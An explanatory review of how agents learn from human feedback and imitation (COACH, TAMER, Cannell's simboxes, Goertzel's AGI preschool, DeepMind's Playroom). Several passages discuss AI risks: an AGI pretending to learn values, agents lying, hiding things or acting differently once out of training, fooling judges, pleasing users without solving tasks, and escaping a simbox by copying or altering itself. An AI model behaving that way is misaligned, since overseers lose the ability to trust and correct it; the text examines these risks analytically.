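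The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the quickest route that avoided some green squares. People gave feedback with a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Each person was told that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. In its first two attempts, the dog either walked through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third attempt every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for its first step.

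The two middle columns of the table show what each interpretation would predict, assuming illustrative values of 2 for walking through the green, 6 for the detour and 10 for the best route.

| What the dog did before | Feedback as long-term worth | Feedback as improvement | Average actual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green | 6 | +4 | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
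| Took the best route | 6 | −4 | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise, so they weren't giving a fixed response to each action. The improvement column doesn't fit perfectly either, because it predicts indifference to a dog that merely repeats itself, and people punished that dog. They may have been annoyed at the lack of progress. Being told in advance how good the dog was may also have encouraged them to compare.

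MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), on the idea of improvement. It treats feedback as an *advantage*, the difference between an action and the agent's current standard:

f = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then follows its current policy, and V is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. As the agent adopts a good action, V rises to Q and the difference shrinks to zero. A trainer whose feedback follows this difference will praise a new skill warmly and then praise it less and less, which fits the decline in Cobot's reward.

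COACH stores no prediction of the feedback. It changes the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The policy π has adjustable weights θ, and α sets the size of each change. The last term is the direction that shifts the weights to make the action more likely. Praise moves the weights in that direction, blame moves them in the opposite direction, and silence leaves them unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that these updates settle on a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage. A trainer can only approximate the advantage, because they have to guess the agent's policy from its behavior.

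COACH also handles praised loops differently. Once an agent always circles, circling is its usual behavior and has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who praises only improvement will stop praising it. If the trainer keeps praising it, COACH will strengthen the habit.

TAMER can go wrong when a trainer's praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was, which fell below its estimate for moving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

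In their main demonstration, the same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The trainer taught one of these, going to the cylinder, by getting the robot to follow the ball there and then giving a large reward for the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies COACH was designed for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other people would fare. Some settings also need adjusting for each world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which used a platform built on Minecraft, allowed just over a second for the trainer's reaction, compared with 0.2 seconds for the robot.

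The difference between "good" and "better than before" matters more when teaching conduct than when teaching navigation. A parent whose child used to hit and now only shouts may say "well done". An agent that took this as a lasting verdict would conclude that shouting is good, but the parent means only that it is better than hitting, and will soon object to shouting too. COACH could follow the parent's changing standard, but nobody in these experiments tried to teach this kind of conduct.

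### Getting people to keep teaching

An agent that interprets feedback correctly still needs people to keep giving it. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) put a Tetris-playing TAMER agent on Facebook and recruited 85 people to train it. The first group saw the ordinary training screen. The second also saw a record of their agent's past performance. The third saw both, plus a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and other users. The fourth saw all of this and also received Facebook notifications about their ranking.

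People in the two groups with leaderboards trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents played much better. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, which suggests that they motivated a few enthusiasts without affecting most people. The notifications did not improve the agents further. People who looked at the leaderboard more often tended to have better agents, though keen trainers would probably have looked often and trained well anyway.

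Competition suited Tetris because everyone agreed on what a good score was. Competition among Cobot's residents had probably distorted their feedback. A leaderboard for teaching manners would need a score for manners, and people would then train their agents to raise that score.

### What has changed by 2026

Researchers have largely accepted that praise is not an ordinary reward. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central theoretical contribution of the work on human trainers. It also describes another interpretation, from a 2013 paper by Griffith, Isbell, Thomaz and others, in which "good" is evidence that the action was right but not of how much reward it deserves.

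Recent methods rely less on the exact size of a person's feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji, 2025) converts live scores into comparisons between nearby moments, which limits the damage when a trainer's standards drift over an hour. It then combines the models learned from different people into a consensus that the agent can keep learning from after those people have left. Combining the models removes noise, but it would also average away the kind of personal taste that Cobot's separate learners preserved.

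People's ratings still vary a good deal. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate short recordings of simulated agents. They used the rating scale in different ways, but a new method learned faster from their ratings than an earlier one did. The study was small, but it used real people, whose inconsistencies simulated ratings can miss.

The larger change is that agents can now learn from ordinary replies. A language model can often tell what a remark refers to, which Sophie's algorithm could not do even when the player clicked on the object. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the case of someone who asked for a yes or no, got a longer answer, and complained. The method compares how likely the model was to produce each piece of its answer before and after reading the complaint:

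signal = log P(piece, given the request and the complaint) − log P(piece, given the request alone)

If a word had a probability of 0.4 before the complaint and 0.1 given the complaint, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. As in COACH, the signal is an advantage, a comparison with what the model currently does. But the model itself infers what the complaint implies, so if it infers wrongly, it will be trained on that error.

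*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a simulated user's next message to judge the agent's behaviour just before it, and combines that judgement with a check on whether the agent completed the task. This improved average results across nine kinds of task, mostly because of large gains in telecoms, where the replies were informative, but the agents got worse in some other areas. The check limits how much an agent can gain by pleasing the user without solving the problem. It works because a program can verify that a task is complete, but it is much harder to verify that an agent treated someone fairly.

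## Proposals to raise an AI like a child in a virtual world

Players taught Sophie to bake one recipe, and she could do nothing else. Some researchers have proposed giving an agent a whole childhood in a virtual world, where it would pick up values along with language and everyday skills. The agent would be an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person can. According to a presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science, people already face the problem of passing on values to their children, who are intelligent and independent and can change or reject the values they grew up with.

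Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and several colleagues proposed that people teach young AGIs in something like a nursery school. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes that AGIs grow up together in simulated societies while people watch and judge them. Goertzel's group built a virtual dog, but almost everything else in the two proposals is only a plan.

### A virtual dog and a planned preschool

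In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe PetBrain, a program from Goertzel's company Novamente that controlled a dog in two online 3D worlds, Multiverse and RealXTend. The dog could learn by imitation, from rewards and by exploring. It also had a simple model of emotions and could follow commands and answer questions in basic English.

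PetBrain used what the dog had seen to work out what people meant. Suppose someone says "From here I can see a tree and a ball" and then "Grab it". A standard method based only on the words would first take "it" to mean the tree. PetBrain ruled out the tree because a dog can't grab one, so the dog went for the ball.

Much of the language system consisted of hand-written rules, which the researchers called a stopgap until a more powerful system could learn such rules from experience. One rule, which had a small bearing on honesty, made the dog answer yes-or-no questions with "yes" if its memory contained all the relevant facts and "no" otherwise, even when it didn't know the answer. A parent would soon correct a child who did this, but the dog's rule was fixed, so scolding would not have changed it.

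PetBrain was a small part of a much larger design for human-level AGI, which Goertzel's group was developing in an open-source framework called OpenCog. PetBrain's dog is evidence that an agent can learn tricks and connect words to objects in a virtual world, but its training did not cover fairness or care for others.

As the next step, *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposes a set of environments, modelled loosely on preschools for children, where people would both teach and test early AGIs. It discusses how to build these environments in online virtual worlds and what more advanced schooling might follow. According to *Paper Summary*, a reader's review of the proposal, the curriculum covers language, social skills, logic and mathematics, nonverbal communication, spatial reasoning and handling objects. People would control characters for the AI to socialise with, and a physics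 engine would make objects fall and collide realistically.

The sample tasks include writing a set of instructions, analysing how a machine works, reviewing a piece of music, explaining something in mime, and coaching or counselling someone. The reviewer complains that these tasks assume the AI can already use language, when learning to talk was the main obstacle. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

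Most of the tasks test skills. Counselling comes closest to testing care for others, but a pupil could learn to say comforting things without being inclined to help. The reviewer mentions ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by asking questions, as an example of how easily a program can seem to understand people. Teachers would probably learn more about a pupil's values by watching what it did when it had no task, such as whether it stopped to help another character who was stuck.

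### Five imperatives for pupils and teachers

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2007) ask which principles an early AGI should learn and how people should treat it while it is learning. They start from the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, and want it to apply both ways between people and machines. They therefore reject the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, one of which requires robots to obey people, because they see such obedience as comparable to slavery.

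They propose five imperatives for both sides to follow. The table gives examples of how each might apply in a virtual preschool.

| Imperative | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitability | Act in ways you would want others to copy in a similar situation | A teacher who wants the pupil to share toys also shares |
| Comprehensibility | Act so that others can understand your principles | The teacher explains why a child who fell over goes first |
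| Experiential groundedness | Expect an agent to follow a principle only if it has met many examples | The pupil sees people share toys, food and turns before anyone expects it to share |
| Categorical imperative | Follow principles you would like to see as universal laws | Nobody lies to win a game, because games would be pointless if everyone did |
| Logical coherence | Keep the principles roughly consistent with each other | "Always share" has to fit with "look after what you borrow" |

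These imperatives can conflict, and following any one of them too literally leads to absurd results. Parents who applied the Golden Rule word for word would never wipe a baby's bottom, because they don't want the baby to wipe theirs. Parents who acted only on principles that a two-year-old could understand would look after the child badly. Bugaj and Goertzel therefore treat ethical behaviour as balancing several goals whose importance changes with the situation.

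They give no formula for the balance. They argue that an AGI should learn ethics in a rich social world because the balance is so complex and depends so much on context. They also expect an agent to judge new cases by comparing them with many remembered ones. An agent that also watches other people will collect far more examples than one that learns only from its own actions, and they count this as a strong argument for the Golden Rule.

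Learning by imitation also makes the teachers' behaviour matter more. Bugaj and Goertzel worry that an AGI would copy antisocial behaviour from the people around it, and would notice when they failed to live up to their own principles. In a virtual world, someone could easily tell an agent to be gentle and then knock cups off a table for fun, which would teach it two incompatible lessons.

Goertzel did not expect upbringing to be enough. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) proposes nine measures, one of which is ethical teaching suited to the system's stage of development. Others include a stable system of goals and close human involvement while an AGI is first learning to improve itself. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that any method can guarantee good behaviour and aim only to make it more likely.

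Goertzel later stated the central idea as a "value learning thesis". According to this thesis, an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it them interactively, through experience, while its intelligence is still growing towards the human level. The timing matters because a system that already had its own goals and was cleverer than its teachers might only pretend to learn. The thesis concerns systems approaching human intelligence, so an experiment with a virtual dog that fetches balls could hardly confirm or refute it.

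### Cannell's simulated societies

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (often shortened to "LOVE in a simbox"), Cannell (2022) gives people a much smaller part in the upbringing. A *simbox* is a simulation sandbox in which agents are born, grow up, cooperate and compete. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds.

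Cannell argues that learning what others value is the easy part. An agent that has to trade with its neighbours, or compete with them for food, needs to predict what they will do, so it will form a model of their feelings and goals anyway. The difficulty is getting it to care. Cannell's agents would develop in four steps:

1. At first, each agent tries to increase its own power to act, which gives it something to learn from even when nobody rewards it.
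2. As it learns to predict the world, it also learns to predict other agents and what they want.
3. A built-in circuit finds the part of the agent's network that represents what others want and connects it to the agent's own goals.
4. By the end of childhood, serving others has replaced gaining power as its main goal.

Cannell calls the third step "correlation-guided proxy matching" and thinks that human brains do something similar. Babies seem to be born with a crude face detector that responds to patterns little more detailed than a smiley face. It tends to be active at the same time as the much better face-recognition circuits that the baby is learning, and this correlation lets older parts of the brain find and use the new circuits. Similarly, a simple distress detector could help an agent find its own, much richer understanding of when others are suffering.

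As a shortcut, designers could also raise a first generation of agents, find the circuits that represent other agents' interests, and build copies of those circuits into the next generation as detectors.

The matching could still go wrong if an agent's early experiences were too unusual, much as a young bird can imprint on the wrong animal. The change of goals also has to come at the right time. If it comes too early, the agent may not have learned enough about others to help them, and if it comes too late, the agent may be both powerful and selfish.

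People serve mainly as judges in this scheme. Cannell would put agents in situations where their choices greatly affect others, and panels of people would score how altruistic those choices were. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. AI systems would learn to predict the scores to allow judging on a larger scale, and designers would develop the most promising kinds of agent further.

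Cannell's agents would never see their scores or know that anyone was judging them, so they would have no opportunity to learn to please people without doing what those people really wanted. Cobot and the TAMER agents could in principle have learned to do this, because they learned directly from people's approval.

However, the designers would still be selecting for the judges' approval. Suppose that one design in 100 produces altruists, which always pass the test, and that the judges wrongly pass 5% of the other designs. About six of every 100 designs would pass, and only one of those would be altruistic. Further tests would help only if they caught the designs that had fooled the judges.

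The values in a simbox would also belong to other simulated agents, not to people. Cannell relies on a general disposition to help whoever is around, which would later extend to humans. That disposition might be hard to distinguish from favouring one's own kind. Cannell expects simulated agents to share most of their neural networks to save memory, and he warns that too much sharing would produce a "hivemind". An agent that was kind to near-copies of itself might be much less kind to people.

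### Magic, religion and the final choice

Cannell's worlds have to tempt a successful agent to be selfish. In the most ambitious of the proposed tests, an agent gains enough power to decide what happens to everyone. It can sacrifice its own life to bring all the other agents back to life, or it can rule forever without them. The experimenters could then copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask which world they would rather live in. Their answers would show how they thought the winners had treated them.

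Cannell would contain the agents by raising them with no knowledge of computing or simulation and letting very little information out of the simbox. Magic would replace technology in the virtual world. Working out a system of spells would test an agent's intelligence and could give it dangerous powers, without teaching it anything about computers.

Cannell also discusses religion at length. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so its good deeds reveal little about its values. World designers would therefore have to write belief systems without divine judgement after death. Cannell takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which was not much concerned with an afterlife.

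Peter McCluskey (2022), whose *Blog post review* is generally sympathetic to the proposal, thinks this idea assumes too close a resemblance between AIs and humans. He also suspects that a simulated population large enough to develop such religions would cost too much to run. But the underlying problem could arise without religion, because an agent that expected its neighbours to reward a good reputation would have a similar motive, and designers can't easily remove reputation from a society.

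### Empowerment as a substitute for values

The "E" in LOVE stands for *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. Cannell suggests that an AGI may not need a detailed model of what people value, because it could help them by increasing their power to act. Money, health and freedom of movement, for example, are useful for nearly any goal.

In its standard form, empowerment is

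E(*s*) = max [H(outcome) − H(outcome | actions)]

where *s* is the present situation. H is entropy, which here measures how varied the possible outcomes are. The second term is the variety that remains once the person's actions are known, so subtracting it removes differences that are due to chance. The maximum is taken over all the ways in which the person could choose their actions.

If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can reach only two places because a door is locked has an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If unlocking the door lets them reach eight places, their empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But if a gale blew them to one of the eight places at random, their empowerment would be zero, because their actions would not affect where they ended up.

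Cannell's post is a design sketch and reports no experiments. Its closest experimental support is *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), which trained one agent to help another, the "leader", without telling the helper what the leader wanted. In one scenario, the leader could earn a reward by reaching an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper got no reward for the apple and aimed only to maximise the leader's *choice*, for instance the number of different situations the leader could reach within a few moves.

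Choice is easier to estimate than empowerment because the helper can learn it by watching the leader. To calculate empowerment, the helper would need to know every action open to the leader and have a simulator in which to try them. Across three kinds of environment, helpers that maximised choice did about as well as helpers trained to cooperate on the leader's actual goal, and sometimes better.

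Franzmeyer and colleagues also found that maximising the leader's choice sometimes led to poor help. This could happen with their simplest measure, which estimates choice from how evenly the leader's probabilities are spread over its possible next moves. A leader that knows exactly where it wants to go therefore appears to have very little choice.

This experiment is evidence that an agent can be useful without knowing anyone's goals. It is less informative about upbringing, because the leaders were programs and the researchers wrote the aim of helping into the reward from the start, so no helper had to outgrow selfishness. Cannell acknowledges that the experiment avoids the hard problem of connecting an agent's learned understanding of others to its own goals.

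*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language models. It trains assistants to take over the obvious, general parts of a task rather than tailor their help to a particular set of preferences. This may make a good assistant, but by design the assistant doesn't learn the person's values.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AGI safe, doubts that empowerment is a good enough substitute. People gain power partly to use it, and using it often leaves them with fewer options. Someone who spends their savings on a year of travel has less money afterwards but may have lived as they wished. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) argues that an AGI devoted to people's future power would want them never to spend it, and might even try to change them so they no longer wanted to.

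Cannell replied that the AGI could aim to make people as powerful as possible by a fixed date, such as 2048, regardless of how they used that power afterwards. Byrnes accepted that this would remove that problem. Before that date, Cannell would have the AGI learn what people want in the short term. But the AGI would then need to learn a fair number of human wishes, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

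*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses another difficulty, which is that helping one person in a group can disempower the others. For example, an agent that gives one person the only key to a room increases that person's options and reduces everyone else's. Deciding who should have the key requires some idea of fairness, which empowerment doesn't provide.

### Whether an upbringing can work without human instincts

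The main objection to both proposals is that children are not blank slates. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, was responding to AGI designers who had argued at a conference for raising machines in human environments. Armstrong thought they were projecting a theory of children's minds onto a mind that might be entirely alien. If an AGI behaves like a well-brought-up child, its teachers still have to distinguish between four possibilities:

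- It has become friendly.
- It has learned to lie and to hide things.
- It will behave quite differently once it leaves the environment in which people trained and tested it.
- It has misunderstood a category such as "human" or "suffering", because its teachers never thought to explain what seemed obvious to them.

Commenters on the post made the argument about instincts explicit. One pointed out that a monkey, dog or fish raised like a human child would not turn out like one. Children acquire language, bond with their parents and absorb a culture through specific adaptations, which scientists have only partly mapped. Another commenter noted that sociopaths do not reliably take on the values of those around them, even though their brains are almost identical to everyone else's. If such a small difference can prevent an upbringing from instilling values, the far larger difference between a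 brain and a computer program might too.

The argument shows that a learner needs some suitable innate equipment, but not that it has to be human. Dogs learn household rules from people rather well because people bred them for thousands of years to live alongside humans. But breeders started from a social animal that already had many of the relevant instincts.

Goertzel replied to Armstrong in the comments that the case depends on OpenCog's architecture, not on a comparison with children. OpenCog stores its goals as explicit items, with links that record which actions it expects to serve which goals in which circumstances. Teachers could read these links while the system was young and simple to check that it was being kind because it had a goal of being kind, and watch for changes as it matured.

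This would be a useful safeguard against lying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed in the same discussion that deception should be fairly easy to detect in a young system with readable code. He thought the last two of Armstrong's possibilities were much harder to rule out. Reading a system's goals today does not reveal how it will act in very different circumstances, or what it will count as a person in untested cases. He gave the example of a tank detector that works on its training photographs, where every tank is under a cloudy sky, but fails in the real world.

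Goertzel also conceded that the links in a complex OpenCog system might be hard to understand. The safeguard would therefore work best when the agent was least capable and least dangerous. He described his confidence as an intuition and said that the team was too busy building the system to write out a formal argument.

In earlier work, Bugaj and Goertzel also draw a comparison with children, warning that people who restrict an AGI's growth may create the equivalent of a malicious teenager rebelling against its parents. They connect this danger to learning by imitation, but an agent could copy much of what people do without coming to resent rules as a teenager might.

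Goertzel's reply doesn't apply to today's most capable AI systems, because they are large neural networks with no readable list of goals. These systems learn a lot about human concepts from text, so a complete misunderstanding of "suffering" looks less likely than it did in 2012. But knowing the concept doesn't give them a child's motives. In a discussion of *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, a commenter imagines giving a model an internal signal for its own hunger and then training it to predict what people in videos do and say. The model would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict when other people will say they are hungry.

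Cannell accepts that instincts matter and proposes to engineer them. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes likewise calls raising an AGI in a loving human family, with no other safety measures, a tempting but mistaken idea. Both think researchers should try to understand human social instincts well enough to build them into software, but they disagree about how hard this is. Byrnes guesses that there are around 30 separate innate social reactions and suspects that Cannell expects closer to five.

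Nobody has a full list of these instincts yet. Byrnes published a first sketch of how they might work in 2024 and takes the project further in *Social drives 1*. McCluskey notes that evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the right genetic nudges towards altruism, and that searching for them by trial and error in simboxes could take a prohibitive amount of computing. Cannell's shortcut of copying circuits from earlier agents would avoid some of that search, but it needs tools that reliably identify which part of a network represents what others want. Designers would still have to make the agent act on that representation.

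Even so, Cannell's reply is stronger than Goertzel's, because an experiment could show it to be wrong. Researchers could build two sets of agents that differed only in whether they had the engineered instinct, raise both in the same world, and compare how they treated others. If the two sets behaved alike, the instinct would have had no effect.

### From a simple world to a richer one

Passing such a test would show that an agent behaved well in one simulated world. McCluskey asks how large that world would have to be. He thinks a small village could reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that only a bigger society would show how an AGI treats outsiders. Ambition might also go unnoticed in a poor world, because an agent with little to gain from taking over has less reason to try.

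McCluskey sees "a fair amount of promise" in the approach. By default, he still expects it to fail, either because simboxes cost too much to compete with other ways of building AGI or because developers release their systems after too little testing.

Byrnes points to a conflict between testing agents safely and testing them realistically. Agents that have never heard of computers are less likely to try to escape from one. But an AGI in the real world will know about computers, and may realise that it can copy itself, alter its own program or run thousands of times faster than a person. Training that produces well-behaved agents in the simbox could therefore produce badly behaved ones outside it.

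Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned with each other as people born 2,000 years earlier were, despite knowing much more. This offers limited reassurance about AGI, because both groups inherited much the same social instincts, and whether an AGI would have equivalent ones is in dispute. An AGI might also be able to make a thousand copies of itself, which no human in either period could do.

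Byrnes still considers simbox testing an excellent idea and wants researchers to start preparing for it now. He would use it mainly to check designs that researchers already have theoretical reasons to trust, because they can then choose tests based on a theory of how the design might fail. Cannell expects progress to come mostly from tinkering, as it has in the rest of deep learning.

Researchers have begun to experiment with simulated societies of language models, but those models were trained on text about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. To give a model the sheltered childhood that Cannell describes, developers would have to train it from scratch on text with all of those subjects removed.

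## DeepMind's Playhouse, part one: imitating people who play together

In 2020 DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built a virtual world much like the preschool that Goertzel's group had planned, with toys and furniture that people and agents could move around. The agents learned from recordings of people playing with each other in this world, rather than from a teacher inside it. The team called the world the Playroom in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, and the Playhouse from 2021, when it had several connected rooms.

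The program generated a new L-shaped room for every session, whose two longest walls were each 6 to 10 metres long. It scattered mugs, teddies, toy helicopters and other small objects in random colours over the floor and furniture. Each player controlled a simple robot that could move, look around and pick things up, and the two players typed messages to each other. The agents later saw the same kind of room as a coarse image of 96 by 72 pixels, and had a vocabulary of about 550 words.

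### Setters and solvers

In each session, one player, the *setter*, gave an instruction or asked a question, and the other, the *solver*, responded. The setter received a written prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", explored the room, and made up a specific request. The setter ended the session once the solver had succeeded or clearly wasn't going to, and the program ended any session that reached two minutes.

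The team wrote 24 basic prompts and up to 10 modifiers, one of which told setters to refer to objects by colour. The prompts ensured that the recordings covered a range of skills, while the players chose the objects and the wording. One setter, looking at a red toy plane, asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard by the table and lifted that instead, which counted as a success because the keyboard also fitted the request.

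The team recorded 610,608 sessions, in which setters typed 320,144 different messages. The average session lasted 55 seconds, so the recordings amount to just over a year of play, or about two years counting each player's time separately. DeepMind compares this with the time a child needs to become fluent in speech, though it calls the comparison crude. But a child spends those years among people who know them. The Playroom's players were contractors paid by the hour, who swapped roles every half hour, changed partners every hour and did not know who their partner was. They had little opportunity to develop norms of their own, unlike LambdaMOO's residents, who had years of shared history.

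DeepMind sorted possible interactions into four kinds: questions and answers, instructions, play, and dialogue. The 2020 study used only the first two. Free play and dialogue would probably have shown more turn-taking, arguing and giving way, so without them an agent could learn less from the recordings about how people treat each other.

### Why imitation came before feedback

Sophie and the TAMER agents learned from feedback alone, but they had only a few actions to choose from, and their trainers could judge each one. Fifteen times a second, an agent in the Playroom chose how to move, where to look and whether to grab. If it acted at random, it would almost never do what someone asked.

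At one success in 1,000 attempts of two minutes each, a judge would spend about 33 hours watching for every success. The judge's verdicts would also carry very little information, because nearly all of them would be the same. If *p* is the success rate, the most that one verdict can convey is its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds 0.1% of the time, judging whether it succeeded or failed yields about 0.011 bits of information on average. If it succeeds 20% of the time, each judgment yields 0.72 bits, over 60 times as much. Judges could instead say which of two failures was less bad, but DeepMind expected the agent's early progress to be too slight for them to notice.

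A second difficulty is that an agent gets feedback only on the situations it reaches. The gap between a skilled person's performance and the agent's is

gap = Σ π⋆(*s*) × [π⋆(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | *s*)] × Q(*s*, *a*)

summed over all situations *s* and actions *a*. Here π⋆(*s*) is how often the skilled person is in a situation, the bracket compares how likely the person and the agent are to take an action there, and Q is how well things turn out for the agent after that action. The situations that count are therefore the ones skilled people get into, such as standing at the table with the right cup in hand. An untrained agent hardly ever gets that far, so nobody can correct where it puts the cup.

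If the agent acts as people do in the situations people get into, every bracket in the formula is zero and the gap disappears. DeepMind therefore trained the agent to imitate people first and left human judgements for later.

### How small mistakes add up

Behavioural cloning minimises the penalty

L = −Σ ln π(aₜ | o≤ₜ)

where aₜ is what the person did at step *t* and o≤ₜ is everything they had seen and read up to then. If the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the penalty. If it gave a probability of 0.1, the step adds 2.30.

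The agent practises only on situations from the recordings. Once it acts for itself, a small mistake can take it somewhere no person went, such as into a corner facing the wall, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, T the number of steps, and suppose that the agent is lost for good after its first mistake. On average it then loses

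Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ × (T − t + 1)

steps. With ε = 0.001 and a 30-second task of 450 steps, that comes to about 88 steps. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be less than half a step. Doubling the length of the task raises the loss from 88 steps to about 307, so longer tasks suffer disproportionately.

Later theory is more encouraging about cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with this logarithmic penalty the loss can grow only in proportion to the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that the network can represent that behaviour. They also showed that the faster growth can be unavoidable when demonstrators vary. The contractors' behaviour certainly varied across hundreds of thousands of sessions, so the proof does not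 cover the Playroom agents.

### Matching words to pictures

A setter usually sent one message per session, so only about one step in 2,000 contained any words to imitate. Agents trained by cloning alone used language very poorly, however long they trained.

DeepMind gave the network an extra task called *language matching*. The network received what a solver had seen, paired with an instruction from either the same session or a different one, and had to classify whether the two belonged together. When the instruction is "Lift a red robot", something red is usually near the middle of the picture, so the network can improve at matching by learning what "red" and "robot" look like. A second extra task was to classify whether a particular object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The simulator provided the correct answers for this task during training, but the trained agent had no access to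 them.

The agent doesn't learn what to do from either task, but training on them nearly doubled its success rate. This suggests that many of the cloned agent's failures came from not knowing which object people meant.

### A reward for looking human

To help the agent recover from its own mistakes, DeepMind also let it practise in the Playroom, with a second network supplying reward. This network, the *discriminator*, watched about a second of what a solver saw, along with the instruction, and estimated the probability D that the solver was a person. It trained on recordings of people and of the agent, while the agent trained to be mistaken for a person. The agent's reward at each step was

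r = −ln(1 − D)

- If D = 0.1, the discriminator is fairly sure it is watching an agent, and the reward is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11.
- If D = 0.5, it can't tell, and the reward is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.
- If D = 0.9, it is fairly sure it is watching a person, and the reward is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

An agent stuck in a corner looks unlike the people in the recordings, so it gets more reward by getting out. Cloning alone can't teach this, because the agent never practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. *Player-1* (2026), a method for training agents on commercial video games, starts from the same observation.

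In one session an agent had to put a white robot on the bed. The reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When DeepMind ran the discriminator on the same images but changed the robot in the instruction from white to red, the reward almost vanished. So the discriminator had learned something about whether behaviour fits a request. The reward was also high while the agent stood waiting for its instruction, because it looked much like a person doing the same.

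A discriminator can also rely on irrelevant details, such as the exact shade of a few pixels in one recording. The team reduced this risk by randomly cropping, rotating and stretching the images, and by training the discriminator on language matching as well.

This reward could not replace cloning. In a simpler test, which required putting a named object on the bed, an agent trained with the discriminator but without cloning learned nothing. An agent trained by cloning alone seemed to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed. An agent trained with both did much better. This fits DeepMind's argument about human feedback, because an automatic reward is also of little use to an agent that never comes close to success.

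The discriminator's reward also favored short-term behavior. The agent's discount factor was 0.9, so at 15 steps a second, a reward one second away counted for about a fifth of an immediate one. An agent trained this way can learn to look human from moment to moment, but it has little incentive to do something now that will help half a minute later, such as clearing a space before fetching a large object.

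### Agents that play both roles

Practice required someone to set the tasks, so DeepMind trained a single network to act as setter when it received a prompt and as solver otherwise. Two copies then played together. The setter explored the room and typed a request. The solver tried to carry it out and received the discriminator's reward, while the setter learned only by imitation.

At first the setters often asked for impossible things, which wasted the solvers' practice. So for half of the practice sessions, the team recreated a room from the recordings and replayed what the human setter had done in it. This helped noticeably, though a replayed setter can't respond to the solver.

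Human raters watched about 10,000 sessions for each agent and judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked:

| Training | Sessions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning and the two extra tasks | 37% |
| The above, plus the discriminator and practice with agent setters | 47% |
| The above, plus replayed human setters | 57% |
| People, for comparison | over 90% |

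When people played live as setters with the best agent, raters judged it successful 59% of the time. Its results in the replayed sessions were therefore a fair guide to how it would do with a real partner. Individual raters agreed with the majority about 90% of the time, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap between agents and people.

The team also wrote six automatic tests. In one, the solver had to put one object near another, with anything within a metre counted as near. People passed only 65% of the time, presumably because their idea of "near" did not always match the one-metre rule. The best agent passed 37% of the time. It came closer to people's pass rate at lifting a named object (79%, against 93% for people) and fell much further behind at counting (28%, against 85%).

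### The orange duck

To test whether the agent could handle something new or had merely memorised its recordings, DeepMind removed the roughly 23,000 recorded sessions with an orange duck in the room and kept orange ducks out of the practice sessions. The agent still saw other orange objects and ducks in other colours. The team then asked it to lift an orange duck in rooms that also contained ducks of other colours. It did almost as well as an agent whose training had included orange ducks.

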